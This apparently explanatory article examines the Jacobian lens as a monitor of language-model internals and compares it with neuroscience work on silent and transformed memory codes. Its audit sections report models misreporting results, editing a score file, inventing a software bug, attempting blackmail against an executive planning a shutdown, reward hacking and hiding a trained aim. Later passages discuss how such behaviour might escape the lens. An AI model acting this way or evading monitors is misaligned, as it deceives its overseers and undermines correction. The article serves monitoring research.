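On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. It also worked on plans: when the model was about to rhyme "night" with "fight", replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light". The plan also affected the word before the rhyme. Similarly, a decision to misreport could affect the sentences leading up to a false figure.

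These swaps might work only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", so that exchanging the animals also exchanges the answers. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it.

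Nanda's team did not find this pattern in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer worked better than swapping the unspoken concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The poetry and arithmetic tests also failed, which he says may have been because his team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words did replicate, and he considers the core claims confirmed. Still, the best causal evidence that these states carry multi-step reasoning comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

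Some of that evidence does not depend on the lens. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues then built patches from average activations, without using the lens. The patch for 21 changed the answer at about layer 71, the patch for 42 at about layer 79, and the patch for 49 only in the last few layers, as the lens had indicated.

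### How much of a concept lies inside the J-space

Swapping token directions shows that they matter, but the same concept could also be represented elsewhere with equal effect. To compare the two representations, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a part outside it.

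Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time. Although the outside part was much larger, swapping it worked only 28 percent of the time. The outside swap could have worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the outside swap while *clamping* the concept's J-space coordinates to their values from the original run, and the success rate fell to 6 percent.

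This suggests that the J-space carries most of the effect on these questions, but the clamp both blocks the effect through the J-space and keeps the original concept active there. If the outside part represents France while the clamp maintains China inside the J-space, the model receives two conflicting signals. The 6 percent therefore shows that the outside part rarely prevails in such a conflict, but not how often it would determine the answer if the J-space contained neither country.

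The difference was greater when the model had to name a concept it was thinking of, such as a sport. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the part outside it at the same strength. The model itself may therefore have difficulty reporting a state outside the J-space, which would also limit any monitor that relies on questioning the model.

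### Behavior that does not depend on the J-space

A model can need the J-space representation of a piece of information for one task but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the J-space representation of each passage's language for that of another language, for example replacing Spanish with French. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

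A second experiment used 11 passages with lines of roughly equal width. To continue one, a model has to track how many characters it has used in the line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage and the model answered "46". After they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "65".

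| Task | Is the information in the lens? | Does swapping it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | yes | yes |
| Name an author who wrote in it | yes | yes |
| Continue the passage in that language | yes | no |
| Detect a sentence in another language | yes | no |
| State the length of a line | yes | yes |
| Give the first letter of that length | yes | yes |
| Break a line at the right width | no | no |

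Gurnee and colleagues call processing *automatic* when it does not need the J-space and *flexible* when it does. The line breaks are the most important case for monitoring, because a quantity guides the model's output without appearing in the lens. The model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no count, which is stronger evidence than the failed swap. The swap adds little because there were no numbers in the lens to exchange. The lens can probably read numbers, since they appeared in it for the same text once the question required them.

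Other methods can detect the count, which earlier research had already found in the activations of language models. A linear probe can detect information that the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues showed this directly by training probes for properties such as verb tense and removing the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

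The reverse also happened. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the probe for real Python code barely moved. Similarly, "deceive" might appear in the lens only because the prompt mentions deception, so finding the word there is not proof that the model intends to deceive.

Informal evidence also comes from a *natural-language autoencoder*, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Viswanath injected one concept inside the J-space and another outside it, and reports in a forum comment that the model named only the one inside, while the autoencoder read both. The injections were artificial, so natural states outside the J-space may be harder to read.

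To test what a model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. About 25 directions are usually active, so some of the unaffected tasks may have relied on those that remained. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the experiment as deleting the J-space entirely.

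The boundary between the two kinds of processing can also move with training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same layers several times. In the original model, the language of a passage was easier to read from the lens when the task required it. In a version trained further on reasoning, it was always readable. A developer who has checked what the lens shows in a model would need to check again after further training.

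### Alignment audits

The closest parallel to the misreporting assistant comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. "Realistic" appeared in the lens during the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a software bug and invented one. "Fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything that suggested deception. Researchers chose these transcripts and interpreted the readouts by hand, so the cases show what the lens can reveal but not how often it does.

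A larger test placed Sonnet 4.5 in the role of an email assistant that learns that the executive planning to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the lens, but so did "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognized the test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

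Nanda doubts that this result isolates the model's recognition of the test. Removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and leaving it out may change how the model behaves afterward. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs, including the roughly 52 in which it did not mention a test. At the later rate of 13 in 180, one would expect about four attempts in 52 runs. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would help show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model.

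Gurnee and colleagues also gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks (reward hacking), and forced each response to begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", even when the request was to write a credit-card number validator and there was nothing to cheat on. The lens showed almost no such words in a comparison model without this training.

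The words had already appeared after the model trained on documents describing reward hacks but before it had practiced cheating, so they may reflect what the model had read about as well as what it was disposed to do. Nanda was not especially impressed by this test, because he expects this kind of misalignment to have a strong linear direction that is easy to find. A monitor can use a signal that appears on harmless requests to identify a suspicious model, but not to determine which of the model's reports are false.

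The Jacobian lens showed its clearest advantage over the logit lens in a third audit, where it revealed a state that could not be read at the output. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring systems favored chocolate. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words of the Jacobian lens at the start of the model's responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model, or in the misaligned model when it was read with the logit lens.

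Nanda found this result very impressive because discovering the aim by other means had taken researchers considerable effort. But he cautioned that such training can make a model represent the subject of its training all the time, which a naturally misaligned model might not do. The researchers also knew which two words to count, whereas an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

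### From a word list to an alarm

A list of words does not show how the concepts relate. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognized a staged scenario, when Opus 4.5 recognized fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 invented a software bug. Only the last was deception by the model, so a monitor that flagged every "fake" would also flag cases where a model correctly detected someone else's deception.

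Comparing several models can remove some irrelevant words. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) looks for secret cooperation between AI agents by comparing the concepts in a pair's J-spaces with those of other agents in the same conversation. Concepts that all the agents share because of the task cancel out. This helps remove words that come from the topic, but when a single assistant writes a report, there are no other agents to compare it with.

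Gurnee and colleagues tested one automatic score for whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. The score compares how strongly the lens favors "fictional" and "simulation" with how strongly it favors 100 unrelated words. It had an AUROC of 0.853 for identifying the 198 positions, out of about 94,000, that a natural-language autoencoder had flagged in audits of Opus 4.6. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the flagged positions would also flag about 7 percent of the others. That is roughly 65 false alarms for each correct detection, and the autoencoder's labels may be wrong.

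An AI auditor that can examine the context does better with the lens than a fixed threshold might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues gave such an auditor six transcripts and asked it to assess 18 claims about the model's internal states. With the lens, it performed about as well as with the autoencoder on four transcripts but clearly worse on two. In one of these two, the autoencoder had indicated that the model took a user to be Russian before the text contained any obvious clue, and the lens did not show this. The comparison favored the autoencoder because the correct answers came from research that used it.

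Nanda concludes that the lens is most useful for suggesting explanations of strange behavior, which researchers then have to test by other means. He expects many false positives and does not expect it to flag everything important. The lens would therefore help researchers investigate the misreporting assistant after a suspicious report, but it would be a weak basis for stopping reports automatically.

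### Could a practiced lie escape the lens?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a misaligned behavior might become automatic, as the choice of line breaks has, if training reinforces it enough, and that it might then not pass through the J-space. An assistant that has inflated thousands of results might then inflate more without any word for deception appearing in the lens.

None of the audits shows this happening. In the reward-hacking model, the deception words instead became more frequent during the training in which the model practiced cheating. Later safety training reduced them, although the model continued to misbehave on some coding tasks. This is only one model, and its training may have been too short to make cheating automatic. A better test would be to train a model to misreport for much longer and measure whether the words become less frequent while the false reports continue.

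It is hard to predict which behaviors the readout could miss. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining automatic processing as processing independent of the J-space, but this makes it true by definition that automatic behavior bypasses the J-space. They acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a new task will use the J-space. Misreporting seems to require flexible processing when the assistant has to weigh a client's wishes against the measured result, but a fixed habit of rounding accuracy figures upward might not.

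The lens is also limited by the model's vocabulary. It has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that covers about 12,700 common words and can read "blackmail" directly, but it sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Nanda's team found that Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", which appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. A model without such tokens might have the same internal state, but the lens would have no single token to represent it.

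A model might also learn to keep a revealing concept out of the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues told models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in the lens about as often as when they merely mentioned it. It appeared much less often when they told the models it was irrelevant. The models therefore have some control over what the lens shows, though they do not yet appear able to remove a concept from it at will.

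Training can change these contents more deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score, where 1 is the worst, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, so the new contents were largely responsible for the improvement. But rewarding a model for reassuring words in the lens could produce those words without improving its behavior, making the lens less useful as a monitor.

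In the line-length experiment, the count entered the J-space when a question required it, which Dehaene and colleagues see as a clear example of information moving from automatic to accessible processing. This suggests that a monitor could look for information the lens does not show at first by asking about it. The monitor could copy the assistant's run just before the report, ask the copy which figure it is about to give, and read the lens while the copy processes the question. Neuroscientists similarly "ping" the brain with a brief stimulus to reveal a memory that its ongoing activity does not show. But the question could itself lead the copy to settle on a figure that the original had not yet chosen.

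## Silent and transformed codes in the brain

Neuroscientists who study memory face a similar problem, because people and monkeys can remember things that recordings of their brain activity do not show. The two main explanations are *silent codes* and *transformed codes*. A silent code holds information where ongoing activity does not show it, for example in temporary changes to synapses, the connections between neurons. A transformed code is present in the activity, but along directions that differ from those read at another time or place. A different decoder can recover a transformed code from the same recording, but no decoder can find a silent code until it affects activity.

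### How synapses could hold a memory

*‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) reviews evidence that neurons do not always need to keep firing to hold a memory for a few seconds, contrary to the traditional view. In one experiment, monkeys had to remember where to move their eyes while paying attention to a different location. In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for short-term, or *working*, memory, the activity that distinguished the remembered locations disappeared during the attention task, even on trials in which the monkeys later looked at the right place. The activity returned once the attention task was over.

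Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks had proposed a mechanism for such gaps in 2008. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in its outgoing synapses, and for a second or two afterward each new spike releases more of the available transmitter. If $u$ is the fraction released per spike and $U$ is its resting value, then after a burst of firing

$$u(t) = U + (u_0 - U)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

In their model, $U$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 1.5 seconds. If a burst raises $u$ to 0.8, $u$ is still 0.51 after one second of silence and 0.36 after two. The burst also uses up transmitter, but the supply recovers within a few tenths of a second. One second after the burst, the synapses of the neurons that fired are therefore about 2.5 times as strong as those of their neighbors, although none of these neurons is firing.

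The brain can read the memory by sending the same pulse to all the neurons. The group with the stronger synapses responds most, which identifies the memory. Its firing also renews the calcium; otherwise, the trace is nearly gone after five seconds.

Stokes generalizes this idea into a framework. The *activity state* of a network is what its neurons are doing now. Its *hidden state* is everything that determines how they will respond to the next input, including temporary changes in synapses. Each input produces activity that depends on the hidden state, and this activity then changes the hidden state. In this framework, a memory is a change in how the network will respond, which does not require ongoing firing.

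Silent storage would also save energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and Stokes cites an estimate that spikes account for 47 percent of that. But the theory is hard to test directly. Researchers usually infer a connection between two neurons from correlations in their firing, and in one study only 1 to 2 percent of recorded pairs had a measurable direct connection.

### Pinging

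Stokes compares the hidden state to an object underwater that sonar can locate. The sound pulse is the same every time, so differences in the echo must come from the object. *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (Wolff, Ding and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to people, using electrodes on the scalp (EEG).

Twenty-four people saw a faint striped pattern for a fifth of a second and had to remember its angle. Later they saw a second pattern and judged whether it was rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from the first. In half of each person's 1,600 trials, a high-contrast bull's-eye, which they were told to ignore, appeared during the delay. The bull's-eye was always the same, so it contained no information about the angle.

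To decode the angle, Wolff and colleagues compared the voltages at 17 electrodes on one trial with two averages from other trials. One average came from trials with similar angles, and the other from trials with angles turned by 90 degrees. The decoding score was

$$D_{\text{perpendicular}} - D_{\text{similar}},$$

where $D$ is a distance that takes into account how noisy the electrodes are and how they vary together. A positive average score means that the voltages carry information about the angle.

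The score was high while the pattern was visible and fell close to zero during the delay. It rose again after the bull's-eye appeared and was significantly above zero from 140 to 408 milliseconds afterwards. The researchers showed the bull's-eye 60 milliseconds later on some trials than on others, and the recovered signal shifted by the same amount. This indicates that the bull's-eye triggered the signal, rather than people recalling the angle because they expected the test at about that moment.

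However, the delay was not completely silent. In the trials with a bull's-eye, the angle was decodable only intermittently between 632 and 1,000 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and not after that. When Wolff and colleagues used all the trials, which doubled the number, the angle was decodable continuously until 1,400 milliseconds, about when the bull's-eye appeared. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say it is not a definitive test of silent memory.

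*Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) then tested whether the brain's response to a neutral flash reveals memories or only traces of recent sights. Thirty people saw two striped patterns side by side, followed by a cue that told them which one to remember. The angle of the cued pattern could be decoded from the response to a later flash, but the angle of the other pattern could not. Both had been equally visible, so the response depended on what people were trying to remember.

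In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns and knew which one the researchers would test first. The angle of that pattern remained decodable throughout the delay. Decoding of the other angle fell to chance about half a second after the patterns appeared, although people could still recall it later. Both angles were decodable after the flash, but the evidence for the one tested second was fairly weak (p = 0.045 for the average over the response).

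In both experiments, people also judged the relevant angle somewhat more accurately when it was easier to decode from the flash response. But the flash itself did not seem to change the memory. In a third experiment with 20 people, accuracy was about the same with and without it. The pattern of voltages after the flash also didn't resemble the one from when people first saw the angle. A decoder trained on one pattern failed on the other.

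### Were the memories silent?

The case for silent storage depends on the unattended angle, which people remembered although the researchers couldn't decode it before the flash. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalyzed the data in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories* and found that the angle had been decodable all along. They used *alpha power*, the strength of oscillations at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, instead of raw voltage.

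| Memory | Voltage before the flash | Voltage after the flash | Alpha power before the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | decodable | decodable | decodable |
| Unattended but needed later | not decodable | decodable | decodable |
| No longer needed | not decodable | not decodable | not decodable |

The table combines the original results with the reanalysis. The flash recovered only those memories that alpha power already showed.

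Barbosa and colleagues also looked for the unattended angle in the voltages, using methods more sensitive to weak signals. When they pooled all the trials and averaged over the last 200 milliseconds before the flash, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They then divided the recording sessions by how well the angle could be decoded early in the delay. In the better sessions, it remained decodable throughout the delay, including just before the flash. The flash increased decodability only in those sessions.

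A flash may make an active memory easier to decode by reducing noise. Suppose two remembered angles produce voltages that differ by 1 microvolt, and random variation between trials has a standard deviation of 5 microvolts. A threshold halfway between the averages then classifies 54 percent of trials correctly. If the flash halves that standard deviation, accuracy rises to 58 percent, although the memory signal has not changed. Barbosa and colleagues found that flashes reduced the variation between trials. Trials with stronger decoding also had less variation in the 2015 data, but this relationship was not significant in the 2017 data.

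The flash may instead briefly strengthen an existing pattern of activity. Simulations of a network with persistent activity showed this effect and a drop in variation. In a simulated network with silent synaptic storage, variation increased because the flash revived the memory completely on some trials and not at all on others.

Magnetic stimulation provides better evidence for silent storage. A magnetic pulse to the head can also make an unattended memory decodable, and unlike a flash, it affects how well people remember. Barbosa and colleagues found that the pulse increased variation between trials, as the silent model predicts. They caution that small differences in the coil's position could also have caused the increase.

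Later work has not settled the dispute. Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, showed 30 people two colors, one after the other in the same place, and then told them which one to remember. People can remember striped patterns as positions in space, which is a problem because alpha power is sensitive to where people direct their attention. Colors avoid this problem. Both colors could be decoded from alpha power for a short time after the cue, but only the cued one could be by the time of the flash. The flash still made both colors decodable from the voltages.

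Barbosa and colleagues had not found this pattern, in which a flash reveals a memory that could not be decoded from alpha power. The uncued color also affected behavior, shifting people's reports of the cued color slightly away from it, though this shift could have begun before the cue. But the claim that the memory was silent again depends on a failure to decode, which is unreliable evidence. In the same study, the researchers could not decode even the cued color from the voltages after the cue, although they could decode it from alpha power. Kandemir and colleagues use the more cautious term "activity-quiescent".

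Electrodes inside the brain avoid some of the limits of EEG. Benozzo, Ferrucci and colleagues (2026), in *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation in the macaque prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys that compared the distances of two shapes from a central point. A distance from the previous trial pulled the monkeys' judgments toward it. Linear classifiers trained to decode the current distance from the neurons' firing rates worked best on trials whose previous distance was similar to that of the training trials. This effect was strongest early in the trial, when another linear classifier could not decode the previous distance itself. The previous distance became decodable again later in the trial.

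Benozzo and colleagues suggest that the previous distance may have been in a silent state early on, but they define silence as a lack of explicit coding, not a lack of activity. Their result implies that the activity carried some information about the previous distance. If neurons had responded to the current shape the same way whatever came before, the choice of training trials would not have mattered. The previous distance may have changed how neurons responded to the current one without producing a consistent pattern of its own. A linear classifier could then fail to detect it, as in the earlier toy case where misreporting was the product of two signs.

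Recent theories combine the two kinds of storage. *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits of working memory* (Gong, Belledonne and Yildirim, 2026) presents a model in which persistent activity represents how strong a memory is and rapidly changing synapses represent how uncertain it is. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* (2026) describes a newer model by Mongillo and Tsodyks in which a slower synaptic change records when items occurred. The model predicts that blocking this change would impair memory for the order of items but not for the items themselves. Neither model settles whether the brain ever stores a memory with no accompanying activity.

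Barbosa and colleagues accept that neural firing leaves temporary changes in synapses, and they cite evidence that even discarded memories leave such traces. But they see much weaker evidence that people can deliberately keep a memory in synapses alone. Visual pinging has not settled whether people can, because an active memory too weak for the decoder to detect would produce similar results.

### Preparing a movement without making it

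The second explanation, a transformed code, has firmer support. While a monkey waits for a signal to reach for a target, neurons in its motor cortex are already active in a pattern that depends on the coming reach, but its arm stays still. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues explained in 2014 that the arm can stay still because muscles respond to weighted sums of many neurons' activity, in which changes in different neurons can cancel out.

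Take two neurons with firing rates that differ from their resting levels by $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a muscle that receives their sum:

$$m = n_1 + n_2.$$

The neurons are at $(+5, -5)$ when the monkey prepares a reach to the left and at $(-5, +5)$ when it prepares a reach to the right. The muscle receives zero in both cases and does not move, but a decoder that subtracts the second neuron from the first gets $+10$ for left and $-10$ for right.

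Activity along the direction $(1, -1)$ is *output-null*, because it has no effect on the muscle. Activity along $(1, 1)$ is *output-potent*. To start the movement, the network can turn the pattern by 90 degrees:

$$(+5, -5) \to (+5, +5), \qquad (-5, +5) \to (-5, -5).$$

The muscle now receives $+10$ for a left reach and $-10$ for a right one. A real muscle can't receive a negative command, so $-10$ here means less drive than at rest. The output-null state did not move the arm during the wait, but it determined which way the arm would move later. The same situation matters for monitoring a model, where the output-aligned reader corresponds to the muscle.

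Kaufman and colleagues recorded from motor cortex in monkeys and used activity during movement to estimate which combinations of neurons drive the muscles. Activity during preparation lay mostly along other combinations, called output-null. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of the research that followed, describes output-null activity as essential to the computation even though it does not drive movement directly.

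### Codes that change over time

A decoder trained on one moment may fail at another even if the information is present at both. With the two motor neurons, the decoder that subtracts $n_2$ from $n_1$ works perfectly during preparation. During the movement, the pattern is $(+5, +5)$ or $(-5, -5)$, and the decoder returns zero for both. If the pattern turns by an angle $\theta$, the decoder's output is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees the output is halved, and beyond 90 degrees it indicates the wrong reach.

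*Cross-temporal decoding* tests whether the brain's code for a piece of information changes over time. Researchers train a decoder on neural activity from each moment and test it on activity from every other moment. The code is stable if every decoder also works at other times. If each decoder works only at or near its own time, the information is present throughout but its code is changing, which neuroscientists call *dynamic coding*.

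Wolff and colleagues found in their 2017 data that, for about the first half second, decoders for the remembered angles worked well only near the time point they were trained on. The code for the attended angle later became stable.

Dynamic codes can preserve more structure than such tests suggest. *Stable and dynamic coding for working memory in primate prefrontal cortex* (Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) studied monkeys that had to remember a location and then look at it. Different groups of neurons carried the location at different times, and individual neurons changed which locations they responded to. But locations with similar patterns of activity at one time also had similar patterns at another. A rotation of the patterns would have this effect, because it preserves the distances between them. A decoder that followed the rotation could therefore read the location as well as before.

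Activity can also change without affecting a decoder. In *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory* (2020), Wolff, Jochim and colleagues flashed neutral stimuli at different times in the delay. The responses differed over time, but the coding scheme for the remembered angle remained the same. For example, if the passage of time added $(3, 3)$ to every pattern of activity in two neurons, and the memory lay along $(1, -1)$, the decoder $n_1 - n_2$ would give the same answer before and after.

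### Turning a sensation into a memory

Rotation can also protect a memory. Brain areas that process sounds constantly receive new input, which could overwrite the memory of earlier sounds. In 2021, Libby and Buschman recorded neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that heard sequences of sounds, and reported that the sensory code and the memory code were perpendicular.

They found two types of neuron that together produce the rotation. *Stable* neurons preferred the same sound while the mouse heard it and afterward. *Switching* neurons reversed their preference. Suppose that a stable neuron and a switching neuron respond to sounds A and B as follows, again measured from rest:

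| | Hearing the sound | Remembering it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound A | (+5, +5) | (+5, −5) |
| Sound B | (−5, −5) | (−5, +5) |

If the mouse remembers A while it hears B, and the two patterns simply add, the neurons are at

$$(+5, -5) + (-5, -5) = (0, -10).$$

The sum of the two numbers is $-10$, which identifies B as the current sound. The first minus the second is $+10$, which identifies A as the remembered one. Without the rotation, the memory of A would still be $(+5, +5)$, so adding B would give $(0, 0)$ and both sounds would be lost.

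Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021) reports that the researchers were surprised that these two types of neuron were enough. In their simulations, this mechanism needed fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives. It is uncertain how far the result generalizes. *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues, 2025) still describes how the brain keeps new sensations from interfering with memories as largely unknown, and compares several possible solutions in artificial networks with recordings from monkeys.

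A decoder trained while the mouse hears a sound would fail during the memory period, so a researcher using only that decoder might conclude that the memory was silent. In the 2017 pinging study, decoders trained on the original image also failed after the flash. That failure alone could mean either that the memory came from a hidden state or that its code had changed.

### A decision signal that the decision did not need

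Neuroscience also has a clear example of the opposite error, where researchers overestimate the importance of a signal they can easily read. When monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually increase their firing as evidence accumulates, and their activity predicts the monkey's choice. For years, this made LIP a leading candidate for the site of the decision.

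Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this by temporarily silencing LIP with a drug. The monkeys judged the dots about as well as before. Silencing another area, MT, made their judgments much worse, although MT's activity was less closely related to their choices than LIP's. The drug did work in LIP, because it influenced which target the monkeys picked when they were free to choose either. According to UT Austin's *Dr. Alex Huk publishes in Nature*, decision signals may reflect secondary processes, and a strong correlation with choices does not necessarily give access to the computation behind them.

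LIP may still play a part in these decisions despite this result. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022) reports experiments on four monkeys, two judging moving dots and two judging which of two targets appeared first. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain clearly biased their choices at first. The bias faded within a session and shrank over several sessions although the area was still inactive, apparently because other areas had taken over. An experiment that measured only average performance over a long session could miss the effect. The toy model with $\max(y_1, y_2)$ has the same problem, since removing one of two copies does not change the report.

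Researchers have since tried to separate the parts of decision signals that contribute to the choice from those that do not. They often measure the signals by *choice probability*, the AUROC for predicting the choice from the signal. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* (2026) compares choice probability in two visual areas before and after local silencing. If a signal still predicts the choice after the neurons around the electrode have stopped firing, those neurons' contribution to the decision cannot explain the prediction. The same test would help with a deception probe, because a score that stays high after a researcher blocks the computation that leads the model to lie must come from something else.

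### Counterparts in a transformer

Each of these brain mechanisms has a rough counterpart in a language model, and in most cases it is clear where a monitor would look for it.

| In the brain | Nearest counterpart in a transformer | Where a monitor could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Output-null activity | Directions that the unembedding barely registers | The same layer and position, with a probe |
| A code that rotates over time | A code that changes from layer to layer | Each layer, with a reader fitted to it |
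| A memory in temporary synaptic changes | Information cached at earlier token positions | The earlier positions |
| A lasting change in synapses | A disposition in the weights | No activation until a prompt triggers it |

The dark space has much the same role in Qwen as output-null activity, its closest match in the brain. The unembedding barely reads this space, but Qwen relies on it to use a passage. The two may exist for similar reasons. Whatever an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an intermediate result written along the direction for "Paris" would raise the final score for "Paris" whether or not that was the right answer. Writing the result along directions that the unembedding reads only weakly avoids this, much as keeping activity output-null avoids moving the arm too soon.

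Motor cortex has millions of neurons but the arm has only a few dozen muscles, so a vast number of patterns of neural activity can cancel out exactly at the muscles. A language model, by contrast, has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its hidden state, so the state nearly always has some effect on the token scores.

Rotation over time in the brain corresponds to rotation across layers in a model. The logit lens is in effect a cross-temporal test, because it applies a reader that works at the last layer to an earlier one. Its failure at layer 6 is no more evidence of a silent code than a movement decoder's failure during preparation. The tuned lens fits a separate correction to each layer, just as one would fit a separate correction at each time point to follow a rotation in the brain.

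The comparison with the brain is looser here because each layer of a model has its own weights, while the brain uses the same neurons from one moment to the next. Because a layer's weights stay fixed while the model is in use, a researcher can train a probe on layer 16 once and apply it to every later run. The code at that layer may still differ between token positions, so a probe trained on the last token of the prompt could fail in the middle of the report.

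Nothing in a transformer is silent in the way that the synaptic theory describes, but attention comes close. For every token position, an attention head computes a *key*, which determines when later positions read from it, and a *value*, which is the content they receive. The model usually keeps both in a cache. A later position computes a *query* $q$ and receives

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}},$$

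where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at position $i$, and a scaling factor is left out.

Suppose the misreporting assistant read the client's name at position 40 and stored "wants a high figure" in the value there. By position 300, it is describing the experimental setup. If the query matches no key in particular, position 40 receives a weight of 1/300, and its content has almost no effect on the current activation. When the assistant reaches the accuracy figure, the query may match that key. With a match of 8 and scores of 0 everywhere else, the weight on position 40 rises to

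$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 299} \approx 0.91.$$

The stored content now dominates what the head writes. As in the synaptic theory, this content affects the current state only when the right input arrives. The character count that appeared in the Jacobian lens only when a question required it may be an example, though nobody has traced that count to the cache.

The mathematics is similar too. Without the exponential and the normalization, the head would compute

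$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q.$$

The matrix in brackets acts on the query like a set of connections that earlier tokens have temporarily changed. Real transformers keep the exponential, so the match is approximate.

A monitor that reads only the current token could miss the stored content when it reads position 299 and detect it only at position 300, too late to be of much use. The key and the value are computed from the residual-stream vector at position 40, so a probe on that position at the right layer can access everything they contain, but it is hard to know which of the 300 positions to probe.

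A disposition is harder to monitor when it exists only in the weights. For example, a model's tendency to inflate one client's results may exist only there until that client's name comes up. The brain's counterpart is long-term memory, which is stored in lasting changes to synapses. Finding such a disposition requires examining the weights, or exposing it by changing the input or perturbing the model.

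### What a complete recording changes

The dispute over pinging has lasted partly because neuroscientists can measure so little of the brain. The 2015 study decoded memories from 17 electrodes outside the skull. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, and none measures the strength of a synapse. When a decoder fails, the information may be in synapses, in neurons the electrodes don't detect, or in a signal too weak to decode from the available trials.

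A developer can record every activation in a language model, at every layer and position, along with the cache and the weights, so missing recordings cannot explain why a code seems silent. The chosen method of reading the activations may fail, the information may be at another position, or it may exist only in the weights. A researcher can check these possibilities one at a time.

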